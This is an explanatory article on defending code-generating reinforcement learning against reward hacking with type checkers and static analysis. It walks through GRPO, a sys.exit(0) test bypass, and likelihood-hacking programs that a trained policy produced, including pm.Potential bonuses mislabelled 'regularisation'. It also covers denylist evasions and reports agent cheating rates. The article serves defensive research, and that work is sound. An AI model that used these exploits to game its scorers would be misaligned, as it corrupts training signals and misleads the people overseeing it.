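# Type-checking and static analysis as a defence against reward hacking in code-generating reinforcement learning

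## How generated code is scored in training, and where a static check fits

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the task has a checkable outcome, the scoring procedure can be an ordinary computer program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about such training runs, distinguishes it from supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the form of an answer, and from preference tuning, which scores answers with a learned judge.

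Reinforcement learning suits code generation well because a computer can run thousands of generated programs against tests automatically. But tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour, and a program can pass them in ways nobody intended. One defence is to apply a static check, which inspects each program without running it, and give no reward to any program that fails. Programmers have long used the same techniques in type checkers and bug finders.

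In this field, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The scorer is the software that produces the number used in training, such as a test suite, a timer or a proof checker.

### One training step

A prompt might ask for a Python function `is_prime(n)` that returns `True` for prime numbers and `False` for all others. The training system sends this prompt to the policy many times and collects a group of programs, which differ because the sampling is partly random. Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm described below, sampled 64 outputs for each question. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) requested 160 programs for each of five prompts, or 800 per training step.

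A parser then turns each program's text into a syntax tree. A function definition is one node in the tree, the statements inside it are nodes below that, and so on down to single names and numbers. A program with a missing bracket cannot be parsed, so it cannot run. Karwowski and colleagues excluded malformed code from the update.

The static check fits most naturally between parsing and execution. It works on the syntax tree, or on a richer structure that a compiler derives from it. If the check acts as a gate, so that a program must pass it to keep its reward, placing it before execution avoids running programs that will receive no reward. The submitted code is also not yet running during the check, so it has no opportunity to interfere. Tests lack that protection, since they often run in the same process as the program they test.

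Programs that pass the static check go to the scorer, which runs them and returns a number for each. For `is_prime`, the number might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Other tasks have graded rewards, such as one based on the program's speed.

What remains is the update. A score of 1 means little by itself, since it could come from a good program or from an easy prompt, so the algorithm needs an estimate of what the policy usually earns on this prompt. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimisation, gets the estimate from another neural network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* replaced that network with the average score of the group and called the result Group Relative Policy Optimisation, or GRPO. In its mean-centred form, the algorithm gives program $i$ in a group of $G$ programs the advantage

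$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the program's reward. A positive advantage makes every token of the program more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can push those probabilities. Suppose two programs in a group of eight pass the tests. The average is 0.25, so each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing program gets −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

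The original GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued for dropping the division, because prompts that nearly every attempt solves or fails have a small standard deviation and so get extra weight. Karwowski and colleagues dropped it too. Leaving a program's own reward out of the average makes little difference, since *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that this only multiplies every advantage by $G/(G-1)$.

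The formula uses only a program's reward, so a program that fools the scorer gets the same advantage as one that solves the task. Cheating gets the largest advantage on hard prompts. If one program out of 160 passes by a trick and the other 159 attempt the task and fail, the trick gets an advantage of 0.99, about twice what a passing program gets when half the group passes. Dividing by the standard deviation raises that ratio to more than twelve.

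### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. An exploit is a program or agent action that earns reward it should not.

Here is a simple one. Suppose the scorer pastes its tests below the submitted program, runs the combined file, and grants a reward of 1 if the process ends with exit status 0, which by convention signals that no error occurred. The policy submits this:

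```python
import sys

def is_prime(n):
    return True

sys.exit(0)
```

The last line ends the process with status 0 before Python reaches the first test, so the program earns full reward even though the function is wrong for 4, 6, 8 and infinitely many other numbers.

An engineer can repair this scorer in a few minutes, for instance by requiring evidence that the last test ran. It is harder to tell whether such repairs could ever be complete, but a theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues bears on the question. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* separates the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which the designers care about. It calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In its example, a robot's owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic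 alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but lower on the true reward. The paper proves that if all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair is unhackable only in uninteresting cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically.

That result shows only that some change to the policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Training may never find that change, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. But a test suite with a static check in front of it is still a proxy, though probably a better one, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be unhackable.

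Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Models also cheat after training. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its model tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test. These figures come from trained agents doing ordinary tasks, so they do not measure how often a model cheats during training.

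### Syntax-tree rules, type systems and proof checkers

Static checks differ in what they can establish. The weakest kind in common use is a rule about the syntax tree. To block the exploit above, a rule could search each program's tree for a call to `sys.exit` and reject the program if it finds one. A set of such rules is a denylist, which rejects named constructs and permits everything else. These rules are quick to write and run, and they work in any language that has a parser.

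A denylist is easy to evade because the same behaviour can be written in many ways. A check that bans `sys.exit(0)` can miss `raise SystemExit(0)`, which also ends the process, and `getattr(sys, "ex" + "it")(0)`, which never contains the word "exit". Python looks up the name only when the program runs. Python is dynamically typed, and *Implementing and Executing Static Analysis Using LLVM and CodeChecker* (2024) makes the general point that much less can be determined about programs in such languages before they run. An allowlist permits only named constructs, so it rejects variants that the designer never thought of. It also rejects honest programs that use something harmless that isn't on the list.

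A type system goes further by assigning a type to every expression, such as "integer" or "function from integers to true-or-false values", and accepting a program only if its parts fit together under fixed rules. Because the rules derive a program's type from the types of its parts, it is possible to prove a statement about every program they accept. Ordinary type systems guarantee modest things, such as that a program never divides a number by text. More elaborate ones also track what a function may do besides return a value. With such a system, a scorer could require a version of `is_prime` that takes an integer, returns true or false, and cannot end the process. The exploit would then fail however it was written. Karwowski and colleagues designed type rules against likelihood hacking, in which a program for statistical modelling inflates its own reported score.

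But a program can store the right answers for the tested numbers in a table and return `True` for everything else. Such a program has the right type and never ends the process. Excluding it takes a proof checker, which can verify that a program meets a specification of what `is_prime` should compute. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, stating that for every integer $n$, the function returns true exactly when $n$ is greater than 1 and has no divisor strictly between 1 and $n$. The policy supplies the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker verifies the proof step by step. Lean, a language for mathematics and programming, works this way. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, automates much of the proof, with hints from the programmer.

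A proof checker can enforce any property that its formal language can express and that the policy can prove. But someone has to write a correct specification for each task, and the policy has to learn to produce proofs as well as code.

### Soundness, false rejection and Rice's theorem

A check is sound if it accepts only programs that have the stated property. A check that is sound for the property "never ends the process early" can still accept a program that looks up memorised answers in a table, because that program has the property. Soundness covers only the stated property, so a program can still hack the reward by violating a property that nobody stated.

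The opposite error is a false rejection, which means rejecting a program that solves the task honestly. A denylist containing `sys.exit` will reject a correct `is_prime` that calls it to stop the program when given a negative number, even if no test uses a negative number. Type systems make the same kind of error. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a survey of the case for formal verification, gives the example `fun x -> x x`, a function that applies its argument to itself. It runs without error when given a function that returns its input, but common type systems reject it because `x` would need a type that contains itself.

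Even a carefully designed static check can produce false rejections, because some error is unavoidable. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether it has a given behavioural property. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, except those that all programs have or that none have.

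With the exit exploit, for example, no checker can always tell whether a submission will reach an exit call. Let Q be any program with no exit call of its own, and consider a submission that runs Q and then calls `sys.exit(0)`. The submission reaches that call if and only if Q finishes, so a checker that could always predict exit calls could also predict whether any such Q finishes. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed around 1936 that no program can do that for every Q.

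Some related questions are still easy to answer. A text search shows whether `sys.exit` occurs in a file. Running a program for ten seconds shows whether it exits within that time on one particular input, but that check is not static and covers only that input.

No checker can decide every question about a program's behaviour, so a designer who insists on soundness must either let the check reject some good programs or have the policy write in a restricted language where the question is decidable. *Software is infrastructure* mentions languages that are expressive enough for device drivers and in which it is still possible to decide whether a program halts. It also mentions Rocq, a proof language that restricts recursion so that every program it accepts must finish. Proof checkers involve a similar tradeoff. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, but the policy has to do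 the hard part, finding the proof, and a good program without one gets no reward.

Many working tools give up soundness instead. *Software is infrastructure* describes a deliberate compromise called "soundiness", in which an analysis is sound apart from a few documented gaps. Giving up some soundness makes sense in tools for human programmers. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) observes that reducing missed errors usually produces more false alarms, and that a practical bug finder should keep false alarms low so that developers take its reports seriously.

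When the programmer is a policy in training, a checker's missed exploits do more damage than its false rejections. Human programmers generally aren't looking for gaps in a bug finder, so most of their mistakes fall into those gaps only by chance. A policy earns reward for any exploit that gets through a gap, and the update then makes that exploit more common in the next batch. A false rejection withholds reward from an honest solution, and if the checker always rejects the same construct, the policy learns to avoid it.

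### When the check cannot decide

Real checkers also cannot analyse some programs at all, either because the program uses a language feature the checker does not support or because the analysis runs out of time. The designer has to decide in advance whether to withhold the reward in these cases (a fail-closed gate) or grant it (a fail-open gate). This choice is separate from the choice between a denylist and an allowlist, and the table shows the common combinations.

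| Gate | An exploit | An honest program | A program the check cannot analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist, fail-open | Loses reward only if it contains a listed construct | Keeps reward unless it contains a listed construct | Keeps reward |
| Denylist, fail-closed | Loses reward only if it contains a listed construct | Keeps reward unless it contains a listed construct | Loses reward |
| Allowlist, fail-closed | Loses reward if it uses anything off the list | Keeps reward if everything it uses is on the list | Loses reward |
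| Sound type or proof check, fail-closed | Loses reward if it lacks the stated property | Keeps reward if the check can establish the property | Loses reward |

A fail-open gate lets a program keep its reward when the checker fails, so faults in the checker don't penalise legitimate programs. Karwowski and colleagues used one in part of their work. Their check needed a translation of each program into another language, and a program that failed to translate kept its reward. However, a fail-open gate also gives the model an incentive to write code that defeats the analyser, and the reward curve doesn't show when this happens. With a fail-closed gate, the same defect in the checker makes legitimate programs lose their reward, but an engineer can at least notice this by reading a sample of the rejections.

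## Probabilistic programs: inflated likelihoods and a type system that excludes them

A probabilistic program is a statistical model written as code. It describes how the data could have been generated, using random draws for unknown quantities, and an inference engine then calculates how likely the real data are under that description. Statisticians write these programs in Stan, a dedicated language, or in PyMC, a Python library. The likelihood looks like a good reward for a policy that writes models, since a better model should make the data more likely.

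But a program can also raise the likelihood it reports without describing the data any better. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. They observed it during training, then designed a small language and proved that no program in it can hack the likelihood. They later turned its rules into checkers for PyMC and Stan.

### Sampling, observing and scoring

While a probabilistic program runs, the engine keeps a running total of log-likelihood, which starts at zero. The instruction `sample(D)` draws a random value from the distribution `D` and does not change the total. `observe(y, D)` adds the logarithm of the probability that `D` assigns to the data point `y`, or of the probability density if `y` is continuous. `score(t)` adds the number `t`, whatever its value.

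Here is a model of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias, in simplified notation:

```
bias = sample(uniform(0, 1))
observe(y1, bernoulli(bias))
observe(y2, bernoulli(bias))
observe(y3, bernoulli(bias))
return bias
```

Suppose the flips came up 1, 1, 0 and one run of the program draws a bias of 0.7. The observations contribute factors of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so the run's total is log 0.147, or −1.92. Logarithms here are natural and measured in nats, and adding one nat multiplies a likelihood by about 2.72.

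Another run would draw another bias. Averaging the likelihood itself (not its logarithm) over every bias the program might draw gives the marginal likelihood, $Z(y)$. For these flips it is

$$Z(1,1,0)=\int_0^1 b^2(1-b)\,db=\frac{1}{12}.$$

The reward is $\log Z(y)$, here −2.48. Few models have an integral this easy, so engines usually estimate $Z$ by random sampling.

Statisticians need the `score` instruction to add expert knowledge or a distribution that the language lacks. Most probabilistic languages have a version of it, such as `target +=` in Stan, `pm.Potential` in PyMC, and `factor` in Pyro and WebPPL. A human modeller gains nothing from inflating a likelihood and so has little reason to misuse `score`, but a policy in training gets its reward from the likelihood.

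### A total of one

The coin program assigns a $Z$ to every possible result, including the ones that did not occur. Three flips have eight possible results. The program gives 1/4 to each of the two in which all flips agree and 1/12 to each of the other six, and these values add up to 1. The same total holds for any genuine probability model, so it can make one result more likely only by making others less likely.

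Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as a breach of that budget. A program $p$ hacks the likelihood if, for some setting $\rho$ of its ordinary inputs,

$$\int Z_{p,\rho}(y)\,dy \neq 1.$$

The integral runs over all possible data and becomes a sum when the data are discrete. Its value is the program's total mass, $M$. Ordinary inputs are the quantities that a model is given and does not predict, such as $x$ in a regression of $y$ on $x$.

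Adding `score(9.21)` to the coin program multiplies every $Z$ by about 10,000. The total mass rises from 1 to about 10,000 and the reward rises by 9.21 nats, although the program's predictions about coins don't change. Deleting the three observations also raises the reward, from the real model's −2.48 to 0. The running total then stays at zero whatever the data are, so all eight results get a $Z$ of 1 and the total mass is 8.

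A program can also read the flips first and set each flip's probability to match. $Z$ is again 1 for every result. One program from the training runs did this with a formula that computed the probability from the observed values. Its reward is 0 in exact arithmetic, so checking for impossibly high rewards would not catch it.

### Counting the same data twice

Whether it pays to observe a data point twice depends on the data. Take a Gaussian with fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a program that observes a single real number $y$ under it two times. The likelihood is the square of the density, so

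$$M=\int \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}\,dy=\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}{2\pi\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ the total mass is about 2.82. If the data really come from this Gaussian, a program that observes them once receives an average reward of 0.88 nats, and a program that observes them twice receives 1.77. A positive log-likelihood is legitimate here because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, and this one peaks at about 4. With $\sigma = 1$ the total mass is only 0.28, and observing twice lowers the average reward from −1.42 to −2.84.

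So whether double counting works can depend on the units of measurement. If a length varies by 0.1 metres, or 10 centimetres, a policy gains by double counting when the data are in metres but loses when they are in centimetres.

With discrete data, double counting never raises the likelihood, because every probability is at most 1 and squaring it cannot make it larger. For example, a Bernoulli distribution gives probability $p$ to 1 and $1-p$ to 0. A program that observes a flip twice under this distribution has total mass $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at most 1 and reaches 1 only when $p$ is 0 or 1.

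The definition still counts the double Bernoulli program as likelihood hacking whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, because its total mass is not 1. The definition covers programs that are not proper probability models, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that such programs do not necessarily earn extra reward. A gate that enforces the definition will therefore reject some programs that only lower their own score.

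### What the policy found in training

Karwowski and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight language model, to write PyMC programs for three binary data points. For each prompt, they drew a hidden bias uniformly between 0 and 1, generated three coin flips from it, and scored all 160 programs for that prompt on the same flips. They estimated the reward, $\log Z$, using sequential Monte Carlo with 500 weighted samples.

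Hacking can be measured on such a small data set because the total mass is a sum of only eight terms. Karwowski and colleagues flagged a program when $|\log M|$ exceeded 0.05, a threshold that allows for errors in the estimates. A simpler sign of hacking is a reward above 0, which no honest program can earn because each of the eight results has a probability of at most 1.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
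| Completed training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs containing `pm.Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the reward cap of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |

Every five steps, Karwowski and colleagues calculated the total mass of five to ten programs. At step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run was not normalised, meaning that its total mass was not 1. The outliers scored between +7 and +20 nats, with +20 being a cap they had imposed to keep training stable.

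Every program that earned more than +3 nats used `pm.Potential` to add a term to the log-likelihood. One of the flagged programs added the following term, where $p$ is the coin's bias, and labelled it "regularisation":

$$-10\,\log\left(|p-0.5|+10^{-6}\right)$$

In statistics, regularisation normally penalises extreme parameter values to prevent overfitting. This term instead adds a bonus that grows as $p$ approaches 0.5 and reaches 138 nats there. Other programs called their bonus "smoothness" or "bias_prior". These labels may not be attempts to deceive, since such names are common in ordinary statistical code and the policy could have learned them there. But they would mislead someone skimming the program, and a check for suspicious names would miss them.

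The catalogue of exploits contains ten patterns. The simplest adds a constant of 9.21 nats, as in the coin example above. Another bonus, $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, appeared independently in three programs across both runs. It is never less than 1.39 nats and grows without limit as the bias $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Two patterns are harder to detect because the injected term depends on the model's random draws. The term can be about zero at any single draw, and the inflation appears only after the engine averages over all draws.

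Another program in the catalogue observes the flips twice, but the second observation adds nothing to the score. It uses a Beta(1,1) distribution, whose density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and log 1 is zero. The whole bonus came from the program's `pm.Potential` term. This is roughly what one would expect with binary data, because counting the data twice under a valid discrete distribution cannot raise the score.

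Because the reward here is not limited to 0 or 1, a single exploit can dominate a GRPO update. If 159 programs in a group score −2 nats each and one scores +20, the exploit gets an advantage of about 21.9, whereas an honest program that beat the group average by one nat would get an advantage of 1.

It is less clear how far training spread the exploits. Programs with `pm.Potential` made up 4.6% of valid programs in one run and 3.6% in the other, and Karwowski and colleagues compare this with a rate below 1% in untrained models. However, that baseline comes from seven language models that don't include the one they trained. Their catalogue also lists a program worth +7.62 nats from step 0 and one worth the full +20 from step 1, before training could have changed the policy much. With 800 programs per step, even a rare exploit shows up almost at once. In six runs without any gate, the exact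 check over all eight results flagged only 11 of 961 sampled programs.

A second experiment is no more conclusive on this point. Karwowski and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to write Stan programs for a regression with one input variable. The policy found a program that adds the sum of its squared prediction errors to the log-likelihood, so that worse predictions get a higher reward. This program received a reward of 1,841.57, against an average of −2.86. But the policy did not learn to write such programs consistently. Its output became less varied until only about 5% of programs were unique, and the average reward levelled off. The share of groups containing a likelihood hack rose slightly over the run, but the confidence interval includes no change. One of the prompts also recommended "unnormalized log density terms" as a high-scoring pattern and gave an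 example that scored the data twice, so the policy did not find every hack by itself.

The experiments establish that a policy sampling hundreds of programs per step will soon find likelihood hacks, and that these can earn far higher rewards than any honest program. It remains open whether longer training would make the hacks common, though their large advantages give good reason to expect it.

### Three restrictions

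Karwowski and colleagues analyse a core language with real numbers, finite types, pairs, conditionals, and the instructions `sample`, `observe` and `score`. The unrestricted version, which they call the unsafe language, allows all the tricks above. The safe language adds three restrictions.

- A program must use each data point exactly once, as the thing it observes in an `observe` instruction, and it may observe nothing except data points. After that, the value becomes an ordinary variable that the program can use freely.
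- The `score` instruction does not exist.
- A program cannot add two densities together. It can still mix them with weights that sum to 1.

The ban on observing anything but data stops programs from using `observe` to do what `score` does. For example, `observe(0, gauss(0, 0.01))` involves no data, yet it adds 3.69 nats to the log-likelihood because that narrow Gaussian has a density of about 39.9 at its centre. The ban on adding densities prevents a similar exploit. The sum of two identical Gaussians has twice the density of a real distribution, so it doubles every likelihood. In PyMC, the nearest equivalent is a custom distribution whose density nobody has shown to integrate to 1.

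Many standard models satisfy all three restrictions, including the coin model, Bayesian regression, and regression in which the input variable is itself uncertain.

### The typing rules

A type checker has to enforce these restrictions by looking at the program alone. Karwowski and colleagues achieve this by keeping data apart from everything else. A typing statement in the safe language has the form

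$$\Gamma;\Delta\vdash p:P(T)$$

and means that the program $p$ returns a random result of type $T$, may use the ordinary variables in the list $\Gamma$, and consumes exactly the data points in the list $\Delta$. The statement for a distribution is shorter, $\Gamma\vdash\mathcal{D}:\mathsf{Prob}(T)$. It has no $\Delta$, so the formula for a distribution cannot mention raw data. Ordinary expressions have no $\Delta$ either.

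In a typing rule, the conditions stand above the line and the conclusion below it. The rule for `observe` is

$$\frac{\Gamma\vdash\mathcal{D}:\mathsf{Prob}(T)}{\Gamma;\,y:T\vdash\mathsf{observe}(y,\mathcal{D}):P(T)}$$

If $\mathcal{D}$ is a proper probability distribution over values of type $T$, then observing a data point $y$ of type $T$ under $\mathcal{D}$ is a valid program that consumes only $y$ and returns its value. Because $\mathcal{D}$ cannot refer to raw data, the exploit that reads a flip before predicting it has no valid type. The types must also match, so a program cannot observe a binary flip under a Beta distribution, which ranges over real numbers.

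Programs grow by means of `let`, which runs one program, stores its result in a variable $v$, and runs another:

$$\frac{\Gamma;\Delta_1\vdash p_1:P(U)\qquad \Gamma,v:U;\,\Delta_2\vdash p_2:P(T)}{\Gamma;\,\Delta_1\sqcup\Delta_2\vdash\mathsf{let}\ v\leftarrow p_1\ \mathsf{in}\ p_2:P(T)}$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ joins two lists that have no data point in common, so the rule divides the data between $p_1$ and $p_2$ without giving any data point to both. The checker rejects the Gaussian program that observes $y$ twice, because typing it would require assigning $y$ to both `observe` statements. The checker doesn't calculate any likelihoods, and it rejects the program whether or not the double counting would have raised the reward.

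A program also fails if it leaves data out. The instructions `sample` and `return` consume no data, so their rules require an empty $\Delta$. A program built only from them therefore cannot have the type the scorer requires, which lists $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ as consumed.

The `let` rule adds $v$ to the list of ordinary variables that $p_2$ may use. If $p_1$ observed a data point, $p_2$ can use that point's value to predict the next one. In a model of daily temperatures, for example, Tuesday's distribution can depend on Monday's observed temperature, but Monday's own distribution cannot.

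Conditionals have a rule of their own:

$$\frac{\Gamma;\Delta_b\vdash p_0:P(2)\qquad\Gamma;\Delta\vdash p_1:P(T)\qquad\Gamma;\Delta\vdash p_2:P(T)}{\Gamma;\,\Delta_b\sqcup\Delta\vdash\mathsf{if}\ p_0\ \mathsf{then}\ p_1\ \mathsf{else}\ p_2:P(T)}$$

Here $p_0$ is a program that returns true or false (the type 2 has two values), and the two branches must consume the same data. Suppose instead that a program tosses a coin, observes a real number $y$ under a Gaussian on heads, and ignores $y$ on tails. The tails branch adds a positive constant to the likelihood, so the integral of the likelihood over all real $y$ is infinite.

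The rule also prevents a program from branching on raw data. Suppose a program could observe $y$ under a narrow Gaussian centred on 1 when $y$ is positive, and under one centred on −1 otherwise. Each Gaussian would contribute a mass of almost 1, for a total of almost 2. A program may toss a coin to choose between the two Gaussians, because each then gets only half the weight.

### Why the rules are enough

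The soundness theorem states that every program with a type in the safe language has a total mass of exactly 1, for every setting of its ordinary inputs. Karwowski and colleagues prove it by induction on the typing rules, showing that each rule produces a program of total mass 1 if the smaller programs it combines each have total mass 1.

The proof first shows that every distribution in the safe language is normalised, then turns to programs. Standard formulas show that Gaussians and Bernoullis are normalised. A mixture of two normalised distributions with weights $w$ and $1-w$ has mass $w\cdot 1+(1-w)\cdot 1=1$.

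The programs `return(t)` and `sample(D)` consume no data and have a total weight of 1, as required. For `observe(y, D)`, the likelihood $Z(y)$ is the density of $\mathcal{D}$ at $y$, and a density integrates to 1.

The case of `let` takes more work. Write $y_1$ for the data that $p_1$ consumes and $y_2$ for the data that $p_2$ consumes. When $p_1$ runs on $y_1$, it produces a result $u$ with some weight, which the measure $\mu_{y_1}$ describes. The likelihood of the combined program averages over those results:

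$$Z_p(y_1,y_2)=\int Z_{p_2}(u,y_2)\,d\mu_{y_1}(u)$$

To get the total mass, integrate over $y_1$ and $y_2$, and take the integral over $y_2$ first:

$$M=\int\!\int\left(\int Z_{p_2}(u,y_2)\,dy_2\right)d\mu_{y_1}(u)\,dy_1$$

By the induction hypothesis, the integral in brackets is 1 for every value of $u$. This leaves the total weight of $p_1$ on $y_1$, which is $Z_{p_1}(y_1)$, and its integral over $y_1$ is 1 by the same hypothesis.

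This argument depends on the division of the data. If $p_2$ could also observe $y_1$, the integral over $y_2$ would leave a factor that depends on $y_1$, and the full integral might not equal 1. In the Gaussian example, that factor is the second copy of the density.

For a conditional, let $w_1(y_b)$ and $w_2(y_b)$ be the weights with which $p_0$ selects each branch after consuming its own data $y_b$. Then

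$$Z_p(y_b,y)=w_1(y_b)\,Z_{p_1}(y)+w_2(y_b)\,Z_{p_2}(y).$$

Both branch likelihoods integrate to 1 over $y$, which leaves $w_1(y_b)+w_2(y_b)$. This sum is the likelihood of $p_0$, which integrates to 1 over $y_b$.

The only technical difficulty is changing the order of integration, which is not valid for every kind of measure. Karwowski and colleagues use s-finite kernels, a class of measures from the theory of probabilistic programming. They show that every program in the language belongs to this class, for which a known theorem makes the change valid.

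### What the reward measures once the mass is one

The reason for insisting on a total mass of 1 is that the reward then measures how well the program predicts. Suppose the scorer evaluates programs on held-out data, which the policy has not seen, and these data come from a true distribution with density $h$. If $p$ has total mass 1, its likelihood is itself a probability density, $q_p$, and its average reward is

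$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\log q_p(y)]=\int h(y)\log h(y)\,dy-\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,q_p).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the program's, the average of $\log h(y)-\log q_p(y)$ over true data. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The other term on the right does not depend on the program, so the program with the highest average reward is the one with the smallest divergence.

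For a program with some other finite total mass, the likelihood is $M$ times a proper density, and the same calculation gives

$$\text{average reward}=\text{constant}-\mathrm{KL}+\log M.$$

A policy can therefore raise its reward by predicting better or by inflating $M$. In the Gaussian example with $\sigma=0.1$, double counting adds log 2.82, or 1.04 nats. But the squared density is narrower than the true one by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which subtracts 0.15 nats of divergence. The net gain is 0.88 nats, which matches the figures above. The safe language fixes $\log M$ at zero, so a policy can raise the average only by predicting better.

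*Agentic Distributional Regression* (Tedesco and Finazzi, 2026) describes a system outside reinforcement learning that relies on the same identity. A language model agent examines a data set and writes a short Python program that predicts the distribution of one variable from others. The program must return a distribution built from a library of normalised parts, such as Gaussians, mixtures and products. Separate software evaluates the density on new data, so the program never handles a likelihood. One of the library's tools predicts one variable and then uses its value to predict the next, as `let` allows in the safe language.

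Their results suggest that working only with normalised distributions need not reduce accuracy much. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the method had the best average rank of twelve methods across twelve public data sets. In a simulation, some of the data lay on a ring, for which the library has no distribution. The agent approximated the ring with a combination of Gaussians and came closer to the truth than either of the two established methods in the comparison, though one of five runs on the same data failed badly. Because the agent searches for a good program while its weights stay fixed, these results do not show how well such a library would resist a policy that trains on the score. *RefineStat* (2025) does not show this either, since it restricts what a small language model can write while generating a probabilistic program, without modifying the model.

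### What the theorem leaves out

A program can have a total mass of 1 and still earn an undeserved reward. If the scorer uses data that the policy has seen, the policy can copy that data into the program as constants. A coin program that gives probability 1 to exactly the flips in its prompt is a proper model, passes the type checker and earns the maximum honest reward of 0. For continuous data there is no maximum, because a Gaussian centred on a known value can have an arbitrarily small standard deviation. Scoring on held-out data, as the divergence result assumes, prevents this overfitting. The three-flip experiment used the likelihood of the training data as the reward, so the divergence result would not have applied there even with a perfect type checker.

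The divergence result also assumes that the true data have a density. Rounded measurements do not, because they fall on a limited set of values with positive probability. A program that treats them as real numbers can place a very narrow spike on each value and get a huge likelihood while keeping its total mass at 1. Karwowski and colleagues note that even a safe program can have an infinite $Z$ at particular data points. This is harmless when such points have probability zero, but rounded data might include one. Tedesco and Finazzi exclude discrete data from their method and set a minimum of $10^{-6}$ for every standard deviation. Under that limit, a single Gaussian can still give a log-likelihood of up to 12.9 nats per data point.

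Some of the gaps are between the mathematical language and a real one. The proof uses exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which round and overflow. A program with a valid type could exploit rounding or overflow to report a likelihood that its own formulas do not give. The safe language also has no recursion and no functions that take other functions as arguments. Recursion particularly complicates the rule that a program must use each data point exactly once, because the number of times a recursive program reaches an `observe` instruction can depend on its random draws. Karwowski and colleagues warn that type checking might become undecidable if the language allowed recursion.

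The theorem's guarantee also depends on a trusted base of software and choices that must be correct. Every distribution in the library has to be normalised, whatever parameters a program passes to it. The core language replaces bad parameters, so a Gaussian with a negative standard deviation gets a standard deviation of 1, and a real implementation needs an equally safe response. An engineer also has to declare which inputs are data. If they list $y$ among the ordinary inputs by mistake, a program can read it and predict it perfectly, and the type checker will accept the program.

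Finally, the theorem concerns the exact value of $Z$, while most scorers can only estimate it. A policy might learn to write properly normalised programs for which the sampling method overestimates the likelihood, and no rule about the program's text would prevent this. Karwowski and colleagues expect such attacks to matter more for complex models, where exact calculation is infeasible. Numerical error made results harder to interpret even in the three-flip experiment. When they audited the 108 programs with positive rewards from the two main runs, they found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 and could not determine whether it had occurred in the other 22.

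## SafePyMC and SafeStan: the type rules turned into working checkers

The soundness theorem covers a small mathematical language that nobody uses to write real statistical models, so Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers that apply its rules to existing languages. SafePyMC inspects the model that a PyMC program builds and blocks the kind of exploit that appeared in training. SafeStan inspects the source code of a Stan program and is meant to provide a stricter guarantee, that every program it accepts has a total mass of 1.

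### SafePyMC and the model graph

A PyMC program is ordinary Python code that creates random variables one at a time. *PyMC*, the paper describing the library, explains that distributions are objects from PyTensor, a library for symbolic calculation. PyMC links these objects into a graph. The coin model's graph has a node for the bias and a node for the flips, with a link showing that the flips depend on the bias. The inference engine uses the graph to calculate the likelihood.

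SafePyMC inspects the finished graph before inference begins. It rejects a model that does any of the following:

- It contains a `pm.Potential` term, PyMC's version of `score`.
- It uses a custom density, through `DensityDist` or `CustomDist`.
- It fails to connect its observations to the data that the scorer supplied.

Checking the graph exposes the simplest attempts to disguise a term. A program can assemble the name `Potential` from two strings, or label the term "regularisation", but the term still appears in the graph.

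SafePyMC also doesn't need to calculate how much a term adds to the score, which helps it catch exploits that numerical checks can miss. All ten patterns in the exploit catalogue use `pm.Potential`, and SafePyMC's first rule excludes them all. Two of them add a term that averages zero but still raises the likelihood. For example, a term that adds 2 nats on half of a model's random draws and subtracts 2 on the other half multiplies an otherwise constant likelihood by 3.76, because the gains outweigh the losses when the engine averages likelihoods instead of logarithms. Another pattern adds $\log(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of flips. This adds 1.39 nats for three flips, but the program still scored −0.51, so a search for rewards above 0 would miss it.

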